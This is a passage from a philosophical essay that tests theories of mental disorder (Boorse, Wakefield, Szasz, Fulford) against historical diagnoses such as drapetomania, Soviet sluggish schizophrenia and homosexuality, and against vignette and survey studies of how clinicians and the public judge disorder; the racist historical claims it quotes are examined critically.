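
Bolton's supporters could rely instead on whether a person can understand and weigh her decision. This might protect Helen better than any definition of disorder, because she can demonstrate that ability herself. She knows what she gave away and that she won't get it back, and she can explain why she thinks it was worth it. But her brother will say that she would have stayed if she had weighed it properly.

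## Would the criteria have caught past errors?

Anna, Ruth and Helen are invented, so we can't check whether a diagnosis of them was correct. Past diagnoses are a harder test, because real doctors made them and later doctors rejected some of them. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, quotes a 1997 passage in which Boorse says that requiring a biological dysfunction brings nearly all the benefits of his own theory, including "preventing political abuse of medical vocabulary". If Boorse is right, the requirement should have stopped doctors from diagnosing runaway slaves and Soviet dissidents with mental disorders, without making them overlook real diseases. It should also have worked with the information available at the time, because a correction a century later would not have helped the patients.

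### A disease of running away

Samuel Cartwright, the Louisiana physician who invented drapetomania, published his report in May 1851 in a medical journal that the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) describes as reputable. An abridged text, Cartwright's *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, contains these claims:

1. The symptom of the disease is "absconding from service".
2. It is as much a disease of the mind as any other form of insanity, and easier to cure.
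3. God intended black people to be submissive, so submission is their natural state.
4. Owners disturb this state by treating slaves as equals or by treating them cruelly.
5. Owners can prevent the disease with good food, warm houses and a ban on visiting neighbours at night. They should whip slaves who are sulky "without cause".

Cartwright says what the mind of an enslaved person is for, how it fails, what causes the failure and how to correct it, which is nearly everything a dysfunction test requires. If he had applied the test himself, drapetomania would have passed. It would also have met a harm requirement, because he thought enslaved people who held their heads too high should be punished for "their own good".

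Wakefield can say that Cartwright understood what a disorder is but was wrong about the facts. Nothing in human evolution suggests that natural selection designed one group of people to serve another. But Darwin did not publish *On the Origin of Species* until 1859, so anyone who wanted to refute Cartwright in 1851 needed other evidence.

Cartwright's account of why enslaved people ran away fits almost any escape, because he held that an owner's harshness or friendliness could cause the illness. Frederick Douglass had escaped from slavery and published his reasons in 1845, and any reader could understand them. White people ran away from masters too. Benjamin Franklin left his apprenticeship in 1723, and nobody thought he had a disease. To treat the two men differently, Cartwright had to claim that black and white people have different natures.

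His evidence for this was poor even by the standards of 1851. In a letter that July, which Altonen reproduces, Cartwright argued that black labourers chose to work bareheaded in a sun that would blister a white man, and that their dark colour extended to the membranes and the brain. Neither claim, even if true, would have shown whether anyone was made to obey. He also hoped that politicians would use his findings to help save the Union, which does not refute him but was a good reason to ask for better evidence.

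Boorse's theory is somewhat vulnerable here because it allows separate reference classes for different races. Suppose a planter's doctor compares enslaved people only with one another. Most do not run away, and those who do may be shot or starve in the woods. The doctor could conclude that whatever normally keeps people out of danger works badly in runaways. A defender of Boorse would answer that nothing is malfunctioning in a man who weighs the danger and runs anyway, and that slave patrols created the danger. That is a good answer, but it depends on the doctor being willing to count the patrols as the problem.

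Cartwright described a second disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica, which he said overseers called "rascality". He claimed that people with it broke tools, spoiled crops and seemed not to feel punishment, and that their bodies always showed lesions sufficient to explain the symptoms. Szasz's criterion would therefore have excluded drapetomania, for which he names no lesion, but anyone who took Cartwright's word would have had to accept dysaesthesia. Other doctors could have examined the same people for the lesions. Cartwright also knew of a rival explanation, because he complained that northern physicians had noticed the symptoms and blamed slavery for them. He replied that free black people had the disease most often, but he gives no figures.

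The criteria based on a person's own aims do better. An enslaved woman who escapes to a free state has done what she intended, so Fulford would have no reason to call her ill, and DeYoung and Krueger would say she has made progress towards her goal. But these criteria only work if the doctor asks her what she wants and believes the answer, and Cartwright thought a properly treated slave would not want to leave.

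### Schizophrenia without psychosis

Soviet psychiatrists had a more respectable theory, which *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* traces to research on mild schizophrenia that began in Moscow in 1924. The researchers assumed that a weak organic process, perhaps a toxic one, was slowly advancing in these patients. Andrei Snezhnevsky and his Moscow school later made "sluggish schizophrenia" part of a very broad concept of schizophrenia, while Western psychiatrists were narrowing theirs. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, sluggish schizophrenia usually showed only in indirect signs and minor changes of personality. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* notes that a Soviet doctor could diagnose it in someone with no psychotic symptoms.

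Sluggish schizophrenia was the main diagnosis used against Soviet dissidents, thousands of whom were forced into hospital, according to Robert van Voren's *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021). People were hospitalized for conduct such as handing out leaflets, and the authorities classed trying to emigrate as a "socially dangerous" act, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* (1989). Soviet doctors stretched other diagnoses too. According to Psychiatric News, they listed "unitary activity", which seems to have meant devotion to a single cause, as a sign of psychopathy.

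Some of these psychiatrists probably believed what they wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost in Psychiatry* reports that ordinary Soviet citizens could not see why anyone in his right mind would do something as hopeless and dangerous as protest. The psychiatrists were puzzled too, and their diagnosis gave them an explanation. *By any Other Name …* argues that Snezhnevsky probably did not design his model to declare healthy people ill, and that in a country with independent courts and an independent medical profession it would have been just another classification. But the police and the KGB let psychiatrists know which diagnosis they wanted, and a psychiatrist who refused could lose his job or face prosecution.

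Like Cartwright, the Soviet psychiatrists claimed a dysfunction, in their case a slow organic process that a doctor could not observe and inferred from what the patient did. An engineer might hand out leaflets, lose his job over it and tell the doctor that he does not care. The doctor then records that the engineer has a fixed belief that he can reform the state, has declined at work and is emotionally cold. We can test this record by crossing out the leaflets and everything that followed from them. If the engineer sleeps well, thinks clearly and is fond of his children, no symptom remains, unless he also hears voices when he is alone.

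A careful reader could have tried this in 1971, when psychiatrists' reports on dissidents reached the West, without knowing what causes schizophrenia. A dysfunction requirement would have helped by prompting her to ask what had failed in the engineer apart from his obedience. It would have done little to restrain a doctor who already believed in the hidden process or feared the KGB.

Boorse's theory has trouble with this case too, because few people protest in a police state and those who do tend to die younger. A doctor could therefore classify the engineer's recklessness as subnormal functioning. Wakefield can answer that the engineer's fear may be working normally if he knows the risk and accepts it. To refute this, the doctor would have to show that the engineer could not feel fear or could not understand what would happen to him.

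The World Psychiatric Association debated the abuse from 1971 to 1989. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* recounts that the association condemned the Soviets in 1977, and that they withdrew in 1983 and returned on conditions six years later. In the spring of 1989, the Soviet government let a delegation of American psychiatrists and forensic experts interview patients whose confinement looked political. According to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*, the Americans chose the patients themselves and visited four hospitals they had named only a week before arriving. Their report, published that July, described widespread "hyperdiagnosis", the stretching of categories to cover normal behaviour, and found it most often in people diagnosed with schizophrenia. In *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, Peter Reddaway (1989) told an American commission that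 same month that Soviet journals had themselves begun to report large-scale abuse going back decades.

This is good evidence that the abuse happened, but we can't tell from it how many diagnoses were wrong, because the delegation picked the cases that looked suspicious. Some patients were also hard to judge. Carpenter, a member of the delegation, told Psychiatric News that one man might have had a touch of hypomania or grandiosity, or might have been someone who could have become a charismatic politician. Even if he did have a mild disorder, the state could still have locked him up for his opinions.

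### Hooker's thirty pairs

American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952 and as a "sexual deviation" in 1968, as *Sexual orientation and gender identity* reports. In 1955 a committee of the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry, an American professional body, held that persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult is a symptom of a severe emotional disorder. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker (1957) tested this view in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*. She suspected that few clinicians had examined a gay man who was not a patient or a prisoner.

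Hooker found 30 gay men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation whose members volunteered and persuaded their friends to volunteer too. She matched each man for age, education and IQ with a heterosexual man, whom she usually found through a community group. She excluded anyone in therapy and dropped five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed when she screened them.

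All 60 men took the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, and two tests in which they make up stories about pictures. Two Rorschach experts rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as average. They knew that the sample included gay men but not which men were gay. A third expert rated the stories.

| Judge | Gay men rated average or better | Heterosexual men rated average or better |
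|---|---|---|
| Judge A (inkblots) | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Judge B (inkblots) | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Third judge (stories) | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

None of the judges rated the two groups significantly differently. Hooker then gave the Rorschach judges the records in their matched pairs and asked which man in each pair was gay. Judge A got 17 of the 30 right and Judge B got 18. Someone guessing would get 15 right on average, and 18 or more about 18 per cent of the time. The judges chose the same man in 19 pairs and were right in 12 of them. Hooker took these 12 as a sign that some gay men's records were easy to recognise, but the judges also agreed on the wrong man seven times, so the clues they shared were not very reliable.

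The third judge could usually tell who was gay, because most of the gay men told at least one openly homosexual story. He therefore had an opportunity to mark these men down, but on the whole he didn't. One man's last story surprised him so much that he said he would otherwise have bet 85 to 15 that the man was heterosexual. He added, "If you want proof that a homosexual can be normal, this record does it."

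The study has two serious weaknesses. First, the ratings were noisy, which can hide a real difference. The Rorschach judges gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, although they were within one step of each other on 42. Second, because Hooker had screened out disturbed men, she could not say how common disturbance was among gay men in general. She replied that she was asking whether homosexuality is *necessarily* a symptom of pathology, and that one healthy gay man would be enough to show that it isn't. Her logic is sound, but it assumes that an expert can recognise a healthy man from his test records, and she was cautious about that herself.

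She was probably right about why clinicians believed otherwise. Suppose a city has 1,000 gay men, 50 of them are severely disturbed, and only those 50 ever see a psychiatrist. Every gay man the city's psychiatrists see is disturbed, although 95 per cent of the city's gay men are not. Both Rorschach judges remarked that the records they thought came from gay men were unlike the disturbed ones they knew from their clinics. Anyone could have discovered this long before 1957 by studying gay men who were not patients.

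Hooker's results don't settle whether homosexuality is itself a dysfunction, which is the question Boorse and Wakefield would ask. She tested how well adjusted gay men were. Thirty colour-blind men would presumably be as well adjusted as thirty men with normal sight, yet colour blindness is still a disorder on Boorse's theory. Hooker allowed that someone could still maintain that there was a pathology confined to the men's sexual lives. Her study is nevertheless good evidence against the diagnosis psychiatrists were making, that of a severe emotional disorder.

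The other evidence has a similar limit. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, list Alfred Kinsey's finding that 37 per cent of men had had some homosexual experience, and Ford and Beach's finding that some societies permit homosexual behaviour and that other animals engage in it. These findings show that the behaviour is common and that disapproval of it is not universal, but they do not rule out a disorder, since tooth decay is also common and animals have diseases too.

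### Spitzer's reasons

Robert Spitzer proposed the solution that the American Psychiatric Association's trustees adopted in December 1973. He argued that a mental disorder must involve distress or general impairment in social life, and he observed that many gay people had neither. Some of his colleagues held that heterosexuality was the best way for a person to function and that homosexuality fell short of it. According to Zachar and Kendler, he replied that if falling short of the best were enough for a disorder, psychiatrists would also have to diagnose religious fanatics, racists and male chauvinists.

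That answer works well against anyone who measures people against an ideal. It doesn't affect Boorse, who measures them against what is typical.

Hooker's findings are the kind of evidence Spitzer's definition requires. But distress and impairment can both result from disapproval, as the case of one of Hooker's subjects shows. He had two master's degrees and a long career as a college teacher. The police caught him with another man in what they considered suspicious circumstances, and he lost his career within minutes. One Rorschach judge gave him a 1 and the other a 2. If a doctor had counted his lost career as impairment, he would have met the definition of a disorder because of how others responded to his homosexuality.

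Spitzer discounted harm of this kind for gay people. The change was still a compromise, as he wrote in the abstract of a 1981 paper. A new category, "sexual orientation disturbance", replaced the old one and covered people whose homosexuality troubled them or who wanted to change it. A gay man could therefore still get a diagnosis if his church had taught him to hate himself, though not if he was content.

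### Does harm explain the change?

Boorse's theory still counts homosexuality as a disease, because it makes people less likely to reproduce. If he is right, the doctors of 1952 were correct to call it a disease but wrong about nearly everything they inferred from that, including the need for treatment. Hausman's version, which treats passing on genes as the highest goal, might not count homosexuality as a disease if gay people helped their relatives raise more children, but someone would have to show that they did.

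Wakefield cannot say whether homosexuality involves a dysfunction without knowing how sexual desire develops and what natural selection favoured. He reports that Spitzer never reached a settled opinion on this. As Wakefield reads him, Spitzer didn't need one, because homosexuality did no harm apart from the harm other people caused. In a crowded world with reliable contraception, people had come to value love and sexual satisfaction between partners more than having children, and gay couples could love and satisfy each other too. Wakefield thinks this argument was a brilliant way to avoid a scientific question nobody could answer.

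Wakefield counts a dysfunction as a disorder only if it is harmful by the values of the person's society, so, oddly, a person could stop having a disorder without changing. Suppose that some gay men do have a dysfunction in his sense. In 1952 most Americans thought that a life without a wife and children was a misfortune, so by the values of that year such a man was harmed and had a disorder. By 1973 those values might have changed enough that he no longer had one. Wakefield already accepts that a man with dyslexia has no disorder in a society without writing, so perhaps he can accept this too. But people who think that it was a mistake to diagnose homosexuality as a disorder usually think that it was already a mistake in 1952.

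Boorse attacked Spitzer's reasoning in 1987. He asked why sexuality has to be "interpersonal" to be normal, a requirement that a gay man can meet but a fetishist cannot. He also objected that Spitzer counted the pain of social disapproval as harm for fetishists but ignored it for gay people. Wakefield concedes that some of Spitzer's arguments were inconsistent but thinks his argument about harm still holds.

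In 2024 Boorse argued that neither Spitzer's reasoning nor Wakefield's clarified test of harm spares psychiatry from having to decide whether homosexuality is a dysfunction. He points out that doctors classify a tiny red dot on the skin as a disorder, and that homosexuality affects some people's lives enormously more than that. In a companion paper he concludes that, by Wakefield's clarified test, homosexuality harms every gay person.

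We can grant, for the sake of argument, that a mechanism for directing desire has failed in some gay man. Even if his neighbours are kind to him, he cannot conceive a child with the partner he loves, and many people would call that a loss. If he never wanted children, he has lost nothing by his own wishes. But Wakefield judges harm by social values, and a society that cares about having children could still count this as harm. So Boorse seems right that the harm clause cannot justify the 1973 decision unless the person's own wishes determine what counts as harm.

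Wakefield can reach the same result more simply. In 1973 nobody had shown that homosexuality involved a dysfunction, so he could say that the diagnosis lacked support, whether or not homosexuality harmed anyone. The drawback is that many other diagnoses, including Anna's, lacked the same support.

The criteria based on aims give a clearer answer. One of Hooker's subjects, a 37-year-old ceramics worker, is a good test of them. He had tried very hard to change his sexual orientation and failed. On Fulford's account, this failure probably doesn't count as illness, even though he could not do what he intended, because changing whom one desires is not something people ordinarily just get on and do. He then accepted being gay and had been with the same partner for about six years. DeYoung and Krueger would say that he replaced a goal he couldn't reach with one he could.

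### General paresis

A doctor who distrusted every diagnosis that came with moral disapproval would have avoided these errors but missed general paresis, a common reason for admission to asylums in the nineteenth century. A respectable man of forty would start to boast, spend wildly and visit brothels. Within a few years he would become confused and paralysed, and then die. Many doctors blamed drink or sexual excess.

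In 1822 the French physician Antoine Bayle linked paresis to inflamed membranes around the brain, which he had found at autopsy. Later doctors came to suspect syphilis, and in 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of paresis. The moralists were right that sex was often involved, but wrong if they inferred that the patient only had a bad character.

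Well before 1913, doctors could tell that something had failed in the man. He slurred his words, his hands shook, and his pupils did not shrink in bright light. These signs remain if we cross out the behaviour people disapproved of, the brothels and the spending, as we crossed out the engineer's leaflets. Wakefield could infer a dysfunction from them without knowing the cause, and Boorse could compare the man's speech and memory with those of other men his age. On Fulford's account, the man is ill once he intends to button his coat and can't.

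The first few months are harder to judge, because the man may feel better than he ever has and do everything he sets out to do. If we know only that he has given away his savings, none of the criteria can distinguish him from Helen, so a doctor would have to examine him or wait.

### The four diagnoses compared

In the table, "yes" means the condition meets the criterion. "Then" is the judgment someone who believed in the diagnosis could have made at the time, and "now" is the judgment that present knowledge supports.

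| Diagnosis | Known lesion (Szasz) | Subnormal function (Boorse) | Failed evolved function (Wakefield) | Harm by social values (Wakefield) | Unable to do what one intends (Fulford) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drapetomania | Then no; now no | Then yes, with race as the reference class; now no | Then yes, with God's design in place of evolution; now no | Then yes; now no | Then no; now no |
| Sluggish schizophrenia in dissidents | Then no; now no | Then yes; now doubtful | Then yes; now no evidence | Then yes; now only what the state did to them | Then no; now no |
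| Homosexuality | Then no; now no | Then yes; now yes, according to Boorse | Then yes; now unsettled | Then yes; now disputed | Then no; now no |
| General paresis | Yes from 1822; now yes | Then yes; now yes | Then yes; now yes | Then yes; now yes | Then yes, after the early months; now yes |

Szasz's and Fulford's criteria do best, but the choice of cases favours them. Three of the four are diagnoses that most people now reject, so a criterion that rejects nearly everything will do well. Szasz's criterion would also reject Anna's diagnosis, and anyone who believed Cartwright about the lesions could have used it to justify diagnosing dysaesthesia. Fulford's result depends on taking people's word for what they intended, and a slaveholder or a KGB officer was unlikely to do that.

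Hindsight adds less factual knowledge than we might expect. Critics in 1851 could already see that Cartwright's theory fitted every possible escape, and critics in 1971 could see how little was left of some Soviet diagnoses without the politics. Hindsight supplies the cause of paresis, but doctors could already recognise the disease. Hooker's evidence on homosexuality was published in 1957, sixteen years before the trustees acted on it, and research still hasn't settled whether a dysfunction is involved. Much of what changed after 1957 was how people felt about gay men and women. We may therefore be sure that the old diagnosis was wrong partly because we no longer disapprove of homosexuality. Disapproval could have made a doctor in 1952 just as sure that the diagnosis was right.

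## Do clinicians and the public separate dysfunction from disapproval?

We can only guess how much disapproval influenced Cartwright or the Soviet psychiatrists, because nobody could show them the same patients without the behaviour they objected to. Experimenters can do something close to this by giving people short written cases, called vignettes, and changing one detail to see whether their judgment changes. Wakefield claims that his analysis matches the judgments most people already make, so he predicts that people will call bad behaviour a disorder only if they think something has failed inside the person. If people simply equate disorder with bad behaviour, they should call it a disorder whatever the cause.

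### The same behaviour with two explanations

Conduct disorder is a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules or hurt others. The 1994 edition of the American manual required at least three of 15 symptoms, such as bullying and truancy, together with social or academic impairment. Under the accompanying text, the diagnosis did not apply if the behaviour was just a reaction to the child's surroundings, but the list of criteria left this out. A clinician who followed the list could therefore diagnose a child who was only reacting to their surroundings.

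In an experiment published in 2002, Wakefield and two colleagues tested whether clinicians' judgments agree with the text or with the list. The participants were 117 graduate students in psychology and social work, with an average of about four years of clinical experience. Each student read about two young people. Carlos, 12, bullies classmates, starts fights and has used a baseball bat in one. Judy, 13, shoplifts, lies, skips school and has run away from home.

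Some students read only about these symptoms. Others also learned that Carlos had joined a gang for protection in a dangerous neighbourhood, or that Judy stayed out at night to avoid a relative who threatened to abuse her sexually. In a third version, which suggested an internal dysfunction, Carlos attacked members of his own gang as well as its rivals, and he kept fighting during several months somewhere safer.

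| Version | Carlos has a disorder (% agreeing) | Judy has a disorder (% agreeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| Reaction to surroundings | 2.9 | 13.2 |
| Internal dysfunction | 95.2 | 90.6 |

Every version met the manual's criteria, so a clinician who relied on them would have diagnosed Carlos and Judy every time. The students distinguished having a disorder from needing help. In every version, at least 88 per cent thought that the young person needed professional help. They also distinguished having a disorder from having lasting problems. Nearly half of those who read that Carlos was protecting himself expected his problems to continue into adulthood, though almost none of them thought he had a disorder.

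Other clinicians respond to the explanation too. *Disorder attribution and clinical judgment in the assessment of adolescent antisocial behavior* (Wakefield, Kirk and colleagues) reports a similar experiment with 250 social work students, in which the explanation also affected their views on the young person's prognosis and on medication. *The effect of social context on psychiatrists' judgments of adolescent antisocial behavior* (Hsieh and Kirk, 2003) found the same sensitivity to context among experienced psychiatrists. In the largest study, Pottick, Kirk and colleagues used a national sample of 1,401 social workers, psychologists and psychiatrists, and found that the explanation for the behaviour predicted their judgments better than anything else measured.

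Clinicians do not simply diagnose whatever behaviour they dislike. Although it is easy to disapprove of a boy who hits people with a baseball bat, nearly all the students who knew why he did it declined to call him disordered.

### What the vignettes give away

*Considering Disruptive Behaviors*, an editorial in the same journal issue, called the 2002 experiment "a contrived experimental situation". The students who read the third version hardly had to work out whether something had failed in Carlos, because the story gave evidence for only one answer. They showed that they could use the idea of dysfunction when given the facts. A psychiatrist who sees a boy like Carlos has to find those facts herself, and may have to choose between his mother's account and his headmaster's.

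The students who read only about the symptoms were closer to her position, and they disagreed with one another. About two in five thought Carlos had a disorder, and just over half thought Judy did. The near-unanimity in the other versions is therefore weak evidence of how often clinicians would agree about a real child. Wakefield and his colleagues acknowledged that such judgments may be only modestly reliable in practice.

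The comparison also fails to separate dysfunction from disapproval, because the two rise and fall together across these stories. Readers who learn that Judy is avoiding an abuser have reason both to think that nothing has failed in her and to stop blaming her. Carlos's attacks on friends and enemies alike are evidence of a dysfunction, but they will probably also make readers like him less. A student who diagnosed whoever she disapproved of might therefore have given much the same answers.

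To separate the effects of dysfunction and disapproval, we would need cases that involve only one of them. One could be a boy whose uncles have taught him that robbing tourists is an honourable trade. He plans his robberies carefully, is gentle with his sisters and has never been in danger. Nothing seems to have failed in him, but most readers would not excuse him. If clinicians diagnosed him nearly as often as the Carlos who attacks everyone, this would suggest that disapproval strongly influenced their diagnoses. The girl who is terrified of speaking, and whose neighbours admire her silence, would be a good case of dysfunction without disapproval.

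Earlier work by Hsieh, cited in *Treating the Child or Syndrome* (Pottick, Tian and colleagues, 2017), partly answers this worry. Hsieh asked clinicians what they thought had caused the behaviour. Those who blamed poor impulse control or a brain dysfunction tended to see a disorder, while those who blamed harsh discipline or family conflict tended not to. These beliefs explained part of the effect of context, as we would expect if clinicians were thinking about what had gone wrong and where. Sympathy may account for some of the rest.

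The vignettes also cannot show whether people judge disorder by resemblance to a prototype, as Lilienfeld and Marino think, because a boy who attacks people indiscriminately looks more like a typical patient than one who is defending himself. Hofmann (2017), in *Do health professionals have a prototype concept of disease?*, invited 223 Norwegian health professionals to rank diseases by how typical they are, and concluded that health professionals do not have a prototype concept of disease. Yet Hofstad, Hampton and Hofmann (2020), in *What Makes Some Diseases More Typical than Others?*, report that health professionals tend to see some diseases as more typical than others. Even so, seeing some diseases as more typical would not show that they classify by resemblance. Most people would probably say that 7 is a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know exactly what makes a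 number odd.

### When only the patient's race changes

A clinician can have the right concept of disorder and still apply it unfairly. Pottick and colleagues tested this by also varying whether the youth in the story was Black, White or Hispanic. Clinicians were less likely to see a disorder in minority youths than in White youths with the same symptoms.

Clinicians can respond strongly to context and still diagnose Black and White boys differently, as some invented figures show. Suppose that clinicians diagnose a White boy 90 per cent of the time when the story indicates a dysfunction and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, and a Black boy 80 and 5 per cent of the time. The story greatly changes the rate of diagnosis for both boys, so the clinicians are using the idea of dysfunction. But they miss the Black boy's disorder twice as often (20 per cent against 10), and they wrongly diagnose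 the White boy twice as often (10 per cent against 5).

This bias is the opposite of Cartwright's, because these clinicians may have been readier to see a White boy as ill and a Black or Hispanic boy as a delinquent. Pottick and colleagues worry that White youths then stay in the mental health system while minority youths go to the juvenile courts. If they are right, disapproval can lead clinicians to withhold a diagnosis as well as to give one. A less troubling explanation is that clinicians assume minority boys live in more dangerous places and so have more reason to fight. That might be a fair guess if they knew only the symptoms, but these stories already included an explanation for the behaviour.

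The judgment also depended on the clinician. Psychiatrists were more likely to see a disorder than psychologists, and psychologists more likely than social workers. Clinicians with a psychoanalytic outlook saw disorder more often than those with other approaches, and younger clinicians more often than older ones. The clinicians' race, sex and experience made no difference. The researchers received replies from 48.6 per cent of the people they wrote to, and those who replied were similar to their professions as a whole on most of the characteristics they could check.

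Race also affected views about treatment. In the 2017 paper, Pottick and colleagues analysed answers from 1,540 clinicians with an average of more than 20 years' experience. Each clinician read one vignette and rated 14 treatments. When the vignette indicated a dysfunction, clinicians thought psychiatric medication, family therapy and residential care would work better for a White boy than for a Black or Hispanic one. The White and Black boys were both called Carl and had moved to Los Angeles from Oklahoma. The Hispanic boy was called Carlos and had come from Mexico, so the results for him could reflect clinicians' views of immigrants. With 14 treatments and three versions of the vignette, a few differences might also have appeared by chance, although the three differences found all favoured the White boy.

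Bias can affect different judgments in different ways. Pottick and colleagues cite a 2010 vignette study by Chavez and others in which professionals rated youths with Latino names as more impaired than youths with Anglo names, but thought the youths with Anglo names needed more services. A single score for "bias towards diagnosis" would not have shown this difference.

### What the public counts as a mental disorder

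Clinicians learn a definition of disorder during their training, so their answers may reflect the manual more than any concept that people share. Haslam and Giosan (2002), in *The lay concept of "mental disorder" among American undergraduates*, asked students who had never studied abnormal psychology about 68 conditions, 47 of which were in the manual. The students' ratings fell into three dimensions: social deviancy, harmful dysfunction and peculiarity. Harmful dysfunction and peculiarity each strongly predicted whether the students called a condition a mental disorder, and together accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation between conditions (R = 0.83).

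This seems to support Wakefield, because deviancy was not as strongly linked with disorder. But it helps Ruth less, because someone who never wants company is peculiar even if nobody objects to her, and peculiarity counted toward judgments of disorder separately from harm and dysfunction.

Two decades later, Tse and Haslam (2023), in *What is a mental disorder?*, repeated the exercise with 600 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They wrote 61 vignettes, 37 about DSM-5 conditions and 24 about other things, including selfishness, chronic lateness and migraine. One group of participants rated the features of each condition, and other groups rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether the person had a mental disorder. The features again fell into a few dimensions. The last column of the table shows how many points the disorder rating rose with a one-standard-deviation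 increase in each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Distress, impairment, severity, need for treatment | 0.48 |
| Rarity | Unusual, and outside most people's experience | 0.26 |
| Stigma and blame | Others keep away, the person is responsible, other people are affected | 0.22 |
| Environmental cause | Due to life experience rather than biology | 0.13 |

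Here disapproval does seem to matter, though less than half as much as harm. Being one standard deviation more stigmatised would raise a condition's score by 0.22 points. That wouldn't change whether the average participant calls schizophrenia or lateness a disorder, but it would lift a condition scoring 3.4, just below the middle of the scale, to 3.62, and the average participant would then call it a disorder.

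There are several reasons not to equate this dimension with disapproval. Participants rated whether most people would want to stay away from the person, not whether they would. Judging that someone has a disorder may also lead participants to expect others to avoid him. The dimension includes effects on other people, which can be real injuries. Blame also did not raise every rating, since participants tended to rate conditions as less harmful when they held the person responsible for them.

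Tse and Haslam did not ask participants directly whether something had failed inside the person. They suggest that people may treat rarity as a sign of dysfunction, which would bring their results closer to Wakefield's view. If they do, they might see dysfunction in Ruth because her way of life is unusual, whether or not any mechanism has failed. The correlations come from average ratings of each condition, so they overstate how well we could predict one person's judgment.

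Of the eight character flaws and bad habits in the study, the average participant counted only jealousy and heavy social media use as mental disorders. Cheating, selfishness and malingering did not qualify, so people do not call everything they dislike a disorder. But the average participant did count hikikomori, a prolonged withdrawal from social life that psychiatrists first described in Japan and that DSM-5 does not list. They did not count social anxiety disorder, which is in the manual. These members of the public might therefore make both errors that a criterion should prevent, by diagnosing Ruth, whose life resembles hikikomori from the outside, and overlooking the girl who is terrified of speaking.

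*The Lay Concept of 'Mental Disorder'* (Giosan, Glovsky and Haslam, 2001) found only moderate agreement between people in the United States, Romania and Brazil about which conditions are disorders. The Americans counted considerably more conditions than the Brazilians. Several of the features that people associated with disorder also differed between cultures, so the disagreement may not be only about when a dysfunction is present.

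### Which states do people call diseases?

*What is a disease?* (Tikkinen, Leinonen and colleagues, 2012) reports a Finnish survey on which of 60 "states of being" are diseases. The survey went to random samples of laypeople, doctors and nurses, and to all 200 members of parliament. Of the 6,200 people approached, 3,280 replied. In every group, at least 80 per cent agreed that schizophrenia and autism are diseases, along with obvious cases such as malaria, and at least 80 per cent said that grief and homosexuality are not. Each group was seriously divided on drug addiction and gambling addiction.

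Respondents' view of grief agrees with Wakefield's. In the American study, the average participant did count persistent complex bereavement disorder, a form of grief that does not end when it should, as a disorder. The two surveys used different questions in different countries, but together they suggest that many people distinguish grief from a failure to recover from it. The responses on homosexuality are harder to interpret. Finns may have concluded that nothing has failed in gay people, or they may just have stopped disapproving of them. We cannot tell which if respondents judge only whether something "is a disease".

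The same respondents also said whether taxes should pay for treating each state. Across the 60 states, the share of people who called a state a disease was almost perfectly correlated with the share who would fund its treatment (r = 0.96). The two questions were next to each other on the form, which may have strengthened the correlation. Still, the correlation raises the possibility that some people first decide who deserves help and then use the word "disease" to say so. The American students in Wakefield's experiment thought that Carlos needed help whether or not he had a disorder, but they weren't asked about paying for it.

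Tikkinen, Rutanen and colleagues (2019), in *Public, health professional and legislator perspectives on the concept of psychiatric disease*, examined the 20 states on the list that concern mental health. They added up each person's answers to get a score from 20, for strongly denying that any of the states was a disease, to 100. Psychiatrists averaged 73.5 and laypeople 63.0, with other doctors, nurses and members of parliament in between. The widest gap was over social anxiety disorder, which psychiatrists were 45.5 percentage points more likely to call a disease. Psychiatrists may know more about how disabling such fear can be, or their work may incline them to see disease. The survey has no independent standard for judging who is right, and only 70 psychiatrists took part.

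People also seem to call more conditions diseases than they used to. Tikkinen and colleagues compare their results with a survey from the 1970s, in which 22 per cent of secondary school students and 67 per cent of general practitioners regarded depression as a disease. In Finland in 2010, 75 per cent of laypeople and 94 per cent of doctors outside psychiatry did. Schizophrenia shows a similar rise, but alcoholism does not. The size of the change is uncertain because the earlier survey took place in Britain and Canada, and school students are a poor match for Finnish adults. Haslam calls the gradual widening of concepts related to harm "concept creep". Such widening could mean that people now recognise disorders they used to dismiss as weakness, or that they now mistake ordinary unhappiness for illness, and a rising percentage doesn't show which.

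A condition's name can affect whether people consider it a disease. In *Do you think it's a disease?*, Erueti, Glasziou and colleagues (2012) asked 183 medical students to classify 36 conditions, many of which appeared under both a medical name and an everyday one. The students were more likely to call a condition a disease when it had the medical name. Some people in the Finnish survey recognised "motivational deficiency disorder" as genuine, but *What is disease?* (Moynihan, 2013) points out that it is fictional. The choice of general term seems to matter less. Tse and Haslam found that people applied "mental illness", "mental disorder" and "mental health problem" to almost the same conditions, and that only "psychological issue" was noticeably broader.

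The name of a diagnosis could matter a lot in Ruth's case. Her relatives might hesitate to say that a woman who likes her own company is ill. If a doctor told them that the manual lists schizoid personality disorder, they might become much more confident that she is ill, although they would have learned nothing new about her.

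## If a disorder is real, are the choices it affects mistakes?

To show that Ruth's choice to live alone is a mistake, her relatives would have to show that she does not want to live alone. Proving that something has failed in her would not be enough, because a diagnosis describes how some part of her works, not what she values. A value learner that labelled choices as mistakes because of a diagnosis would go wrong even if every diagnosis it relied on were correct.

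### Healthy mistakes and sensible choices

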